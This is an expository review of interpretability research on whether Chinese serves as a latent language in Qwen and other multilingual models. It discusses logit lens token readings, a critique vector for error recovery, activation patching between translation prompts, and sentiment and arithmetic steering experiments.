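The Qwen display covers every layer and position of the passage, unlike the J-lens examples, so its Chinese tokens can be counted. Of the 200 top tokens, 23 are Chinese, all between layers 2 and 18 of the model's 24. The token 和最 ("and the most") appears three times at the word "best", where it makes some sense. Most of the others, including 了口气 ("sighed"), 逆流 ("upstream") and 疫 ("epidemic"), have no obvious connection to the text. The top token one layer before 最差, at the same position, was 也是中国 ("also China").

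Much of this looks like noise, since the display also contains Greek, Arabic, Persian and Cyrillic tokens and many meaningless fragments. If about a tenth of Qwen3.5's vocabulary is Chinese, picking tokens at random would produce roughly as many Chinese tokens as the display contains. But chance is a poor explanation for 最差, because it fits the next line so well.

He and colleagues published complete logit lens displays for Ministral-3-8B on two other English sentences, and none of the 665 top tokens is Chinese. Those in the early layers include German fragments such as "sohn" and "dorf". The logit lens therefore doesn't produce Chinese in every model, but this comparison can't separate the effect of Qwen's training text from that of its vocabulary.

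### A vector for catching mistakes

In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied how models recover from errors. They took English maths problems and started the model's reasoning with a mistake, such as 3 + 4 = 6. Sometimes the reasoning carried the mistake to a wrong conclusion, but the model still gave the correct final answer.

They averaged the hidden states over the answer tokens in 1,000 such runs and subtracted the average from ordinary runs on the same problems:

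$$v_\ell = \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{recovered}} - \bar{h}_\ell^{\,\text{ordinary}}$$

They call $v_\ell$ the critique vector. Adding it to the hidden states made models better at spotting errors. To interpret the vector, they multiplied it by the unembedding matrix, as in the logit lens, and listed the ten highest-scoring tokens.

For Qwen3-4B at layer 29, the list begins with "wrongly", "Nope" and 而且还 ("and also"), and includes "Actually" and 但却 ("but yet"). Phan and colleagues did the same for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the models DeepSeek made from Qwen2.5. At layer 57, its list includes "Wait", "however", "but", 但实际上 ("but actually"), 却 ("but" or "yet") and 不过 ("however"). They take the mixture of languages as a sign that the vector represents critique across languages.

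This reading is reasonable, but the order of the tokens is weak evidence. In Qwen3-4B, the first token scores 1.78 and the tenth 1.56, and the list also contains punctuation and the fragment "oque".

In the lists from neighbouring layers, Chinese tokens become less common towards the output. In the 32B model, seven of the top ten tokens are Chinese at layer 55, four at layer 56, and three at layers 57 and 58. In Qwen3-4B, the number falls from two at layer 29 to none at layer 33. Llama-2 also shifts from English to the target language near its output, so the decline could be the end of a similar Chinese stage. But the published lists cover only a few late layers of each model, and the vector is a difference between averages, so it may not reflect the language of an ordinary hidden state.

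### Does one token per concept explain the Chinese?

The July group's explanation and the claim that Chinese anchors Qwen's middle layers both predict Chinese tokens when the input is English, but they differ in which concepts should produce them. If Chinese tokens appear because they hold a whole concept, they should appear mainly where English needs several tokens. This explanation gives no reason to expect them where English has a short word. If Chinese anchors the middle layers, Chinese tokens should also appear for everyday concepts, with 花 outranking "flower".

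The published examples only partly support the group's explanation. Common English words usually have their own tokens, so a one-word English equivalent is a rough sign that the concept would have fit in a single English token.

| Token | Meaning | Model | One-word English equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 什么意思 | "what does this mean" | Qwen3.6-27B | None |
| 反问 | "to ask a question in return" | Qwen3.6-27B | None |
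| 大概率 | "most likely" | Qwen3.6-27B | "probably" |
| 最差 | "worst" | Qwen3.5-2B | "worst" |
| 但却 | "but yet" | Qwen3-4B | "but" |
| 但实际上 | "but actually" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | None |
| 却 | "but" or "yet" | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | "but" |

The clearest exception is 最差, because "worst" is just as compact. This favours anchoring, but it is only one token from one sentence. The critique vector in the 32B model fits neither explanation well. At layer 57, it is about equally close to 却 (score 2.64) and "but" (2.58), which better fits a language-agnostic concept representation.

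The single-token limit may also make Chinese more noticeable without making it more common. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (Gong, Huang and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a Llama model has to infer the concept of a black hole, and the J-lens returns only "black". If the concept were "most likely", the J-lens might return only "most" in English, which a researcher would probably ignore. The Chinese token 大概率 expresses the whole idea, so it is much more likely to end up in a paper.

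Gong and colleagues developed a method that could test this. It ranks complete phrases together with single tokens, and they have already applied it to Qwen3.6-27B. When they added the correct phrase to the candidates by hand, it reached the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the model and lens. A researcher could add "what does this mean" as a candidate when Qwen processes the drummer boy line. If the English phrase outranked 什么意思, the Chinese would probably have appeared only because it fits into one token. If 什么意思 still ranked higher, the length of the English phrase would no longer be a good explanation.

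The data from the July search could also show how common the Chinese tokens are. The group recorded the rank of every token in the vocabulary at each layer and position, in texts that included ordinary English prose. A researcher could calculate what share of the top tokens on the English texts are Chinese, before any filtering, and compare it with the share of Chinese tokens in Qwen's vocabulary. Repeating this with a lens built from Chinese texts would show how much the result depends on the lens.

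## Patching and steering experiments

The logit lens can't show what later layers do with a hidden state, so researchers change the state while the model is running and watch the output. Two studies have done this by copying hidden states between prompts in Qwen models. In one, replacing a word's hidden states with an average over five languages helped Qwen1.5-7B translate the word better, which suggests that the model represents the concept in a form that isn't specific to one language. In the other, hidden states copied from prompts that asked for English switched the output of Qwen3.5-9B-Base to English from the middle layers on. Neither study shows that Chinese is the latent language or tests Baichuan-2, the model with the best evidence for it.

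### How activation patching works

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, used activation patching to find the layers at which a model determines the language of its answer and the concept it will express. They started with two translation prompts, each with five worked examples. In the donor prompt, the task is to translate the German word "Buch" ("book") into Italian, and the correct answer is "libro". In the receiving prompt, the task is to translate the French word "citron" ("lemon") into Chinese, and the correct answer is 柠檬.

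The model first processes the donor prompt, and the researchers save the hidden state of the last token after layer $\ell$. The model then processes the receiving prompt. When it has finished the same layer, the researchers overwrite the hidden state of the last token with the saved one:

$$h_\ell^{\text{receiving}} \leftarrow h_\ell^{\text{donor}}$$

The remaining layers run as usual and produce the next token. They can still use the rest of the receiving prompt, because only one position has changed. The researchers repeat the procedure for each layer.

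There are four answers to look for:

| | Concept from the receiving prompt | Concept from the donor prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Language from the receiving prompt | 柠檬 | 书 |
| Language from the donor prompt | "limone" | "libro" |

The answer stays 柠檬 if the copied hidden state carries nothing about the translation, and becomes "libro" if it carries everything. The other two answers would mean that it carries only the language or only the concept.

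A concept can have several correct translations, such as "magasin", "boutique" and "commerce" for "shop" in French. Dumas and colleagues took the alternatives from BabelNet, a multilingual dictionary, and added up the probabilities of their first tokens. They excluded pairs of concepts whose words shared a first token.

### Language before concept in Llama-2

Dumas and colleagues tested Llama-2 7B on 200 pairs of prompts, with 41 concepts in the donor prompts and 38 in the receiving ones. When they copied a hidden state from any layer up to 11, the model still answered 柠檬 (Chinese for "lemon"). From about layer 12 it answered "limone" (Italian for "lemon"), and from about layer 16 it answered "libro" (Italian for "book").

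The "limone" stage shows that Llama-2 determines the target language about four layers before the concept. At layer 13, for example, the copied hidden state already carries the requirement to answer in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. The later layers therefore retrieve the word to translate from the receiving prompt, "citron", producing "limone".

Before layer 12, the last token seems only to mark where the answer belongs. Dumas and colleagues checked this with donor prompts that had the usual layout but random words in random languages, which left no target language to infer. Copying hidden states from these prompts did no harm up to layer 11.

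The order in which language and concept enter may depend on the task. Dumas and colleagues mention a parallel study of factual recall by Fierro and colleagues (2025), in which the two also entered at different layers, but in the reverse order.

The first experiment never produced 书 because at no layer did the prompt's last token encode "book" without also encoding "Italian". To produce it, Dumas and colleagues patched the last token of the word to be translated instead, replacing the hidden states of "citron" with those of "Buch" at layer $\ell$ and every later layer. Llama-2 then gave 书 a very high probability as long as the patching started no later than layer 15. By layer 16, the prompt's last token has already begun to take in the concept from "citron", so the replacement comes too late.

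### Independent or entangled

A German word can therefore lead to a Chinese answer in a prompt whose other words to translate are all French. Dumas and colleagues consider two mechanisms that would allow this. If concept and language are independent, the hidden state of "Buch" is the sum of a part for the concept and a part for the language:

$$h(\text{Buch}) = z_{\text{book}} + z_{\text{German}}$$

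The model can then express $z_{\text{book}}$ in any language it knows. If concept and language are entangled, "Buch" and "livre" have separate representations, and the model needs a separate translation step from each language to each other language. Ten languages would require 90 such steps, whereas a language-independent concept would only need to be expressed in each of the ten languages.

Averaging should separate the two. Under independence, the average over $k$ languages is

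$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h(\text{word}_i) = z_{\text{book}} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} z_{\text{language}_i}$$

so the concept survives intact and only the language parts blur. Under entanglement, the average is a mixture of several words, and no translation step fits it.

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose concept and language are independent, and the four numbers in a hidden state stand for book, lemon, German and Russian:

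$$\text{Buch} = (1, 0, 1, 0), \qquad \text{книга} = (1, 0, 0, 1), \qquad \text{average} = (1, 0, 0.5, 0.5)$$

The value for "book" is still 1. Now suppose they are entangled, and the four numbers stand for the words "Buch", "Zitrone", "книга" and "лимон":

$$\text{Buch} = (1, 0, 0, 0), \qquad \text{книга} = (0, 0, 1, 0), \qquad \text{average} = (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0)$$

A step that translates from German now receives only half of "Buch", along with half of a Russian word that it can't use.

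Dumas and colleagues averaged the hidden states for the same concept from five donor prompts. The words to translate were in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian, and the prompts asked for answers in Italian, Finnish, Spanish, Russian and Korean. They then replaced the hidden states of "citron" in the French-to-Chinese prompt with this average. The probability of 书 ("book") rose above the level it had reached with the German word alone.

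As a control, Dumas and colleagues averaged over five German-to-Italian prompts that differed only in their worked examples. This brought no improvement, so the gain depends on mixing languages. They compare averaging across languages to a majority vote. For example, a German word with two meanings might mislead the model on its own, but the words from the other four languages would outweigh it.

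The result makes independence more likely but doesn't prove it. In the entangled example, nothing in the average points to a lemon. If the model could apply its German-to-Chinese and Russian-to-Chinese steps in parallel, each would contribute half the support for 书, and the model would still output 书. Averaging would fail only if each step needed an unmixed word from one language, or if the steps interfered with each other. Dumas and colleagues expect such interference but don't demonstrate it. Their stronger argument may be that a shared concept is more economical, since a model would otherwise have to maintain a great many parallel translation steps to get the same effect.

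### The results for Qwen1.5

Dumas and colleagues repeated both experiments on Qwen1.5-7B, Llama-3 8B, Mistral 7B and the largest Llama-2. In Qwen1.5, as in the other models, averaging over languages made the correct Chinese answer more probable, while averaging over different examples from one language pair did not. By this test, Qwen1.5 represents concepts independently of language to the same extent as the English-dominant models.

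The two stages are harder to tell apart in Qwen1.5 than in Llama-2 7B because the rise in "limone" between them is smaller. Dumas and colleagues infer that Qwen1.5 works out the target language and the concept in overlapping layers. They present the Qwen1.5 results as graphs and don't give numbers for the layers or the size of the gain, so there are no layer numbers to compare with Llama-2's layers 12 and 16.

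Llama-3 and Mistral also show the smaller rise, so it is not a sign of Chinese training. The cause could also be simpler than overlapping layers, since a model that is weak in Italian will give "limone" a low probability even when the patch works perfectly.

The averaging experiment cannot show whether concepts lie nearer to English words, nearer to Chinese words or far from both, because independence predicts a gain in all three cases. The result is therefore compatible with *Getting More from Less*, which applied the lens to the 1.8B version of Qwen1.5 and found no English before the final answer. Perhaps Qwen1.5 represents concepts in a shared space tied to neither English nor Chinese. But the two results come from models of different sizes, on different tasks, and nobody seems to have applied the lens to the hidden states that Dumas and colleagues averaged.

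### What averaging implies about decoded words

If a concept is independent of language, the middle layers of a model translating "fleur" into Russian could decode as 花 or "flower" without the model having produced either word. In both cases, the later layers would use the same concept to produce "цветок".

This is the concept-space interpretation that Wendler and colleagues preferred for Llama-2. Patching supports it better than the lens could, but the experiment still falls short of establishing it in several ways.

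The most serious problem is that Dumas and colleagues averaged hidden states at the word to be translated, whereas most readings of latent languages, including "flower" in Llama-2, come from the last position of the prompt. The model has to carry the concept from that word to the last position, which Llama-2 begins to do at about layer 16. It could hold a language-neutral concept at the word to be translated and still form an English or Chinese word at the last position before translating it into the target language, and the averaging experiment would give the same result. To rule out such a pivot, researchers would have to average hidden states at the last position, over donor prompts that share a target language.

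One of the five averaged words is Chinese, and the answer must also be in Chinese, so a fifth of the average comes from the hidden state of 书 itself, which the model doesn't have to translate. This could account for some of the gain over using a German word alone, and a Chinese word alone might have done better than either the German word or the average. It doesn't affect the finding that a German word can lead to a Chinese answer. An appendix repeats the averaging for other languages, but the Qwen1.5 results use the set that includes Chinese. Replacing the Chinese word with a Portuguese one would show whether including Chinese contributed to the gain.

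A further experiment by Dumas and colleagues avoids this problem. They prompted Llama-2 to write a dictionary definition of a word in Chinese, but replaced the word's hidden states with the average of the hidden states for Italian, Finnish, Spanish and Korean words for another concept. Llama-2 then defined that other concept in Chinese, although none of the averaged words was Chinese. By an automatic measure, these definitions were at least as similar to BabelNet's as those Llama-2 wrote from an ordinary prompt. Averages from translation prompts worked about equally well, so the finding doesn't seem to depend on the donor prompt's task. They extended the experiment to Aya 23 and Gemma 2, but apparently not to Qwen1.5.

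The experiments used easy concepts from a list of 200 basic English words for things one can draw, such as books and lemons. Nearly every language has words for these with nearly the same meanings, so a model loses nothing by storing each concept once for all languages. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test concepts tied to one language, such as the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods. For a Chinese-dominant model, a good test would be 孝, the duty of children towards their parents, for which English has only the stiff phrase "filial piety". If Chinese plays a special part in such a model, it is more likely to show in words like 孝 than in words like 柠檬 (lemon).

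The five worked examples also prompt the model to translate, and a representation that any language can use is helpful for translation. These results don't show that Qwen1.5 forms the same representation when it continues a Chinese novel in Chinese.

### A layer map of Qwen3.5

Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, used whole sentences instead of single nouns. They tested Google's Gemma 3 4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base. The Qwen model has had no instruction training, which removes one possible source of English that complicated the lens readings of Qwen2.5.

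Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translates well in one direction and badly in another. Qwen3.5, for example, translated 457 sentences well from Hindi into English but badly from Kashmiri into Chinese. Each prompt contained five examples and ended with the name of the target language and a colon. They copied the last token's hidden state at one layer from the successful prompt into the failing one, only while the model generated the first output token. The model wrote the rest of the sentence without further intervention.

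If copying a hidden state improves or changes the translation, the state may have carried the sentence's content or only the target language. To tell which, Qian and Scherrer also copied hidden states from a successful prompt with a different sentence, and an average over all successful prompts. Neither can supply the right content, so if they work as well as the matching hidden state, the effect must come from something the prompts share, such as the language.

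| | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen3.5-9B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of layers | 34 | 32 | 32 |
| Output switches to English | Layer 16 | Layer 18 | Layer 13 |
| Advantage of the matching sentence at that layer | -0.02 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Content starts to transfer | Layer 17 | Layer 19 | Layer 14 |
| Advantage of the matching sentence at that layer | 4.43 | 3.63 | 2.06 |
| Model distinguishes closely related target languages | Layer 24 | Layer 28 | Layer 24 |

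The advantages are in points of chrF++, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference in its characters and words. At layer 18 of Qwen3.5, the replacement hidden states made the model write English in 50% to 79% of cases, depending on the pair of directions and the type of replacement, but the matching sentence had no statistically significant advantage over a different one ($p = 0.12$). The choice of source sentence began to matter at layer 19.

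Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models first default to English, then add the content, and then settle on the target language. For Qwen3.5, the evidence that English is a default is weak. In all six pairs of directions behind the English result, the successful prompt asked for an English translation and included five English translations as examples, so a hidden state from it should carry English. The switch at layer 18 shows when a request for English becomes strong enough to override another language, but not whether Qwen passes through English when asked for Chinese.

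In three of the six pairs, the failing prompt asked for a Chinese translation. Qwen was about to write Chinese, but changing one hidden state in the middle of the model made it write English instead. This would be surprising if Chinese dominated the middle layers. However, the experiment only tested whether English could override Chinese. If a hidden state from a prompt asking for Chinese could also override English at the same layer, neither language would dominate there.

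Qian and Scherrer have some of the data for a fairer comparison. One of their pairs compares English-to-Khmer prompts with English-to-Chinese ones. In Gemma, copying hidden states from the Chinese prompts switched at most 44% of the outputs to Chinese, and for most targets other than English the switch came only at layers 22 to 24. If Qwen3.5 behaved the same way, English would have an advantage over Chinese in a model from a Chinese company. The study includes 336 sentences of this kind for Qwen3.5 but does not report their layer separately. The figure of 28 in the table comes from Norwegian against Swedish and Ukrainian against Russian, which are hard to tell apart in any model.

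The best evidence for a default latent language comes from logit lens results, which Qian and Scherrer report only for Gemma. As Gemma translated from English into Norwegian, the probability of English function words such as "the" rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the output. This resembles the English stage in Llama-2. But English was the source language, so some of the English signal may have carried over from the input. Translating from Chinese into Norwegian would have avoided this problem.

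The early switch in Gemma also occurs for widely used Latin-alphabet languages other than English. This agrees with the first experiment on Llama-2, where a hidden state from layer 12 was enough to replace Chinese with Italian. Common European languages may be easier to impose than others, at least on the models in these studies.

Qian and Scherrer also copied hidden states between reading comprehension questions in different languages, using questions that Qwen3.5 answered correctly in one language and wrongly in another. At the final layer, copying a hidden state from the same question raised accuracy from 2% to 99%, while copying one from a different question gave 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four options. The final layer is an easy case because the hidden state there nearly determines the output. The answer was also a letter from A to D in every language, so the result shows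 that content transfers between languages but not which language, if any, that content was in.

Qian and Scherrer tried to reproduce the switch to English by changing a few features from a sparse autoencoder, but this had practically no effect in Qwen3.5. The autoencoder recovered only 45% to 73% of the hidden states, so the relevant information may have been in the part it missed. More generally, they point out that changing one position at one layer shows what information is available there but not where the model computed it.

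### Steering with English and Chinese words

Activation patching replaces a hidden state, while steering adds a vector that shifts it in a chosen direction. If Chinese anchors the shared space of a Chinese-dominant model, steering in a Chinese direction should affect the model's output even when it is writing in another language, and the effect should be stronger than steering in an equivalent direction from a less important language.

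Wu and colleagues ran similar steering experiments, but only on models in which English dominates. They used Llama-2 and Llama-3 for text, Chameleon for images and SALMONN for sound. They did not steer Baichuan-2, whose middle layers had favoured Chinese in their language readings.

Their main experiment on text changes the sentiment of what the model writes. They recorded Llama-3's hidden states for "Good" and "Bad" at an intermediate layer and subtracted one from the other:

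$$v = h_\ell(\text{Good}) - h_\ell(\text{Bad})$$

They multiplied $v$ by a constant, added the result near the beginning of a Spanish or Chinese text, and had Llama-3 continue the text. Adding the vector should make the continuation more positive, and reversing it should make it more negative. For comparison, they built the same kind of vector from "Bueno" and "Malo" for Spanish and from 好 and 坏 for Chinese.

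On 1,000 openings per language, the English vector worked about as well as the vector in the language of the text. It also didn't disturb the writing much. For Chinese reviews, an automatic score for relevance to the opening was 0.869 without steering and between 0.864 and 0.870 with it. Llama-2 gave very similar results.

Wu and colleagues took the vectors from intermediate layers because a vector made from rows of the unembedding could work across languages even if the languages shared nothing in the middle layers. In the unembedding, the difference between "Good" and "Bad" may already resemble the difference between "Bueno" and "Malo", since the words have parallel uses.

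The experiment supports a shared space in the Llama models, but is weaker evidence that English has a special place in it. If English were special, the English vector should work better on Chinese text than the Chinese vector, or at least better than the Spanish one. A rough tie makes sense if "Good" and 好 led to the same language-neutral concept.

An arithmetic experiment comes closer to testing English itself. Llama models complete "4=1+" with 3. To lower the answer by one, Wu and colleagues added the difference between hidden states for "two" and "three", taken from sums written in English words. At the best steering strength, the models wrote the smaller number and then added what was missing, as in "4=1+2+1", in more than 90% of cases. Hidden states from English number words can evidently steer a calculation in digits. But the experiment didn't include Chinese number words, so we can't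 tell whether 二 and 三 would have worked just as well.

For Chinese-developed models, the closest thing to such a test is the July 2026 study of Qwen3.6-27B. Qwen got worse at recognising wordplay when the researchers pushed its hidden states away from the directions of the ambiguity tokens, several of them Chinese. So directions that decode into Chinese can affect how Qwen handles English text. But the study compared these tokens with random tokens, not with English tokens of the same meaning, so it doesn't show whether it mattered that some were Chinese.

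None of these studies shows that Chinese directions affect a Chinese-dominant model more than directions from other languages do. The sentiment experiment could easily be adapted to test this by steering Baichuan-2 on Spanish openings with vectors of equal length from 好 and 坏, from "Good" and "Bad", and from "Bueno" and "Malo". If the Chinese vector changed the sentiment of the Spanish text more than the English one did, and the order were reversed in Llama-2, the most likely reason would be each model's majority language. Equal effects would suggest that the Chinese words in Baichuan-2's middle layers are labels that the lens attaches to a shared concept.
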